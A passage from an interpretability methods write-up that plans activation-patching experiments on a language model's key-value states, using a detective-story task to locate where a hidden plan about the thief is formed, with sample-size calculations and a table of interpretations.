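A separate measurement, taken where the model chooses the clue, tests whether late layers apply a plan. The experimenter repeats the early swap but resets the state after layer 40 at the last word, "of", to its value in run C. This restores the lower layers' original prediction at that position, while the late layers can still read the gardener from the swapped keys and values. If $D$ falls from 2.2 to −0.7, for example, the late layers produced 2.9 of the 3.8 shift by looking up the plan themselves. If $D$ stays at 2.2, the lower layers at "of" looked it up.

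### Free text and the number of pairs

The experimenter then repeats the swaps, lets the model write the whole story, and counts how often each suspect turns out to be the thief. Small changes in wording can now build on each other, so this version measures the swaps' total effect on the finished story, including any effect passed on through the words the model has already written.

The test needs many samples, because even rounding errors can change a long text. *Stage-Replay Divergence Follows the KV Cache* (2026) compared keys and values computed token by token with ones computed in a single pass, at 16-bit precision. Although the preceding text was identical, 166 of 200 continuations differed. The experimenter should therefore compare the share of stories that accuse each suspect, not the exact wording, and generate the swapped and unswapped stories with the same software settings.

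For the fixed-text version, a standard formula gives the number of task pairs. Let $s$ be the standard deviation of the effect across pairs and $\delta$ the smallest average effect worth detecting. For an 80 percent chance of detecting it at the usual 5 percent significance level,

$$n \approx 7.84\,\frac{s^2}{\delta^2}$$

If $s$ is 1 (also an invented value) and $\delta$ is 0.3, the test needs about 87 pairs, so 100 would leave a small margin. With 32 families of prompts, as in *Written as a Record, Read as an Address*, the test could detect an effect of 0.5. With five pairs, the number used for the line-break result in Gemma-3-27B, it could detect only effects above about 1.25. Each pair needs its own suspects, clues and deciding fact. Ten stories about the same cook and gardener count as one pair, though they improve the measurement of that pair.

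Using 100 pairs also makes a null result informative. The 95 percent confidence interval would extend about 0.2 to either side of the average, so if the late swap averaged zero, we could rule out a late contribution above roughly 5 percent of the full effect.

### Matching results to explanations

In this table, an effect counts only if it exceeds both controls. The third column refers to the measurement at the clue, with the lower layers' prediction reset.

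| Late swap | Early swap | Late layers at the clue | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | Small | Either result | Late layers formed the plan and passed it on |
| Moderate | Large | Either result | Lower layers formed the plan, and late layers passed on a stronger or recoded copy |
| None | Large | Large effect | Lower layers formed the plan and passed it on, and late layers apply it |
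| None | Large | No effect | Lower layers do all of this, and late layers only refine the next token |
| None with fixed text, some with free text | Either result | Either result | The swap changed a few words, and those words steered the story |
| Runs C and G give the same $D$ once the digit is hidden | Not applicable | Not applicable | The model has no stored plan, or works out the thief from the digit whenever it needs to |

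The result in the first row would be the most surprising, because skipping late layers has so little effect on later predictions. Late layers that only copied the thief's identity from an earlier token would not produce this result. The early swap replaces the lower-layer states at every token after the digit, so if the late layers were only copying, the early swap would have a large effect too.

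### What could still go wrong

A large early effect might occur even if the lower layers stored no decision. They might have copied the digit to the following tokens, and the model might compare the times again at the story positions whenever a clue comes up. Changing the rule instead of the digit can help distinguish a stored decision from a repeated comparison. In a new donor run, the cook still leaves at 9, but the thief is whoever left "first", which makes it the gardener. The experimenter moves the donor's states at the tokens after the digit into run C, where the rule still says "last". A stored decision would shift the clue towards "mud". If the model compares the times again under run C's rule, "flour" stays ahead. The result is less clear if the swapped states also hold a copy of the word "first".

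Screening out stories with hints leaves only those in which the model hadn't begun to carry out its plan in the text. These stories may be unusual, or the model may have written them without much of a plan. To measure how soon hints in the text can replace the hidden plan, the experimenter can give the model unscreened stories with the tied prompt, in which both suspects left at 7. If the first 100 tokens are enough to bring $D$ close to its normal value, the hidden plan only has to last for about 100 tokens, because after that the model could use the hints in the text.

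Late layers might form the plan only after the story has begun, for example at the second paragraph break. A swap limited to the prompt would then miss it. Since the text is the same in both runs, the experimenter can extend the late swap to every story position before the clue sentence. The controls then have to cover the same positions, because disturbing 300 tokens does more damage than disturbing ten. If the extended swap works, repeating it on half of the positions at a time shows where the plan is. If swapping either half alone has no effect, the unswapped half probably holds enough of the original plan to make up for the swapped one, and testing one token at a time would have found nothing.
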